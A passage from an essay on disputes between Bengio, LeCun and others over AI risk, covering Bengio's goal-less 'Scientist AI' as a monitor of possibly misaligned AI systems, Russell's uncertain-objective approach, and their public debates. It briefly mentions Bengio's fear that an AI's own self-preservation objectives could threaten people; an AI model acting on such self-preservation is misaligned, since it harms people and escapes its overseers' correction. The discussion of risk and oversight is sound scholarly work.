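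Bengio also wants Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems that act in the world and may be misaligned. This is close to LeCun's earlier idea of using AI to police AI. In 2019 Bengio took Russell's joke about the NRA as an objection to that idea, because the defending AIs would be armed and might have bad objectives of their own. A monitor that has no goals and can only estimate an action's risk avoids both problems, but something else must then have the power to stop the action.

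Russell has continued to study his own alternative, a machine that is uncertain about what people want. He has also published limitations of this approach, in work with Garber and colleagues on what happens when the human and the machine each have information the other lacks.

### LeCun and Bengio argue again

Bengio, who had moderated the 2019 discussion, debated LeCun publicly in 2023. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. At least one viewer complained, as readers of the 2019 thread had, that the two sides talked past each other.

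In October LeCun posted on Facebook, calling on experts who did not believe AI might cause human extinction to speak up. Bengio replied in the comments. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* summarises the argument. Bengio feared that bad actors would use overpowered systems, or that an AI's own self-preservation objectives would threaten people. LeCun thought such threats were imaginary and wanted more attention paid to facts than to hypotheticals. He believed people could keep control of AI by developing it openly together.

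LeCun's complaint about hypotheticals is much the same as the one about the sex of angels. He did not bring up his faith in open development in the thread, and it is in some tension with part of the case he made there. If a model's owners find that it has a bad objective, they can correct their own copy, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded. Openness lets more people look for faults and build defences, but it makes repairs harder to enforce.

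LeCun and Bengio reportedly argued on Facebook again in February 2026, after LeCun had left Meta. The details come from a news aggregator and may be inaccurate. LeCun reportedly called language models intrinsically unsafe because they have no objectives, and Bengio reportedly replied that they do have goals, but implicit ones that nobody controls. Both remarks fit what they have said elsewhere. LeCun's guardrails need an explicit objective that designers can attach them to, and Bengio describes in his talks goals that emerge in training.

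If the report is accurate, LeCun had given up some of the reassurance he offered in 2019, when he and Zador argued that people had little to fear because they would choose the machine's goals. The makers of a language model with no explicit objective can't choose its goals, at least not directly. Bengio would agree with LeCun about that, but they would still differ over what to build instead. LeCun wants machines with objectives that people can read and change, while Bengio wants the most intelligent machines to have no objectives at all.

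That same month Fadi Daou, director of the ethics organisation Globethics, compared Bengio's and LeCun's positions in *Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, 2026). He concluded that both were right, because the world needs safety as well as innovation. This is too simple, since both men claim to offer safety and their designs fail in different ways. But Daou also wrote that the deeper risk behind AI is the human craving for domination and economic advantage. Zador and LeCun had centred their op-ed on the argument that people have that craving and machines don't.
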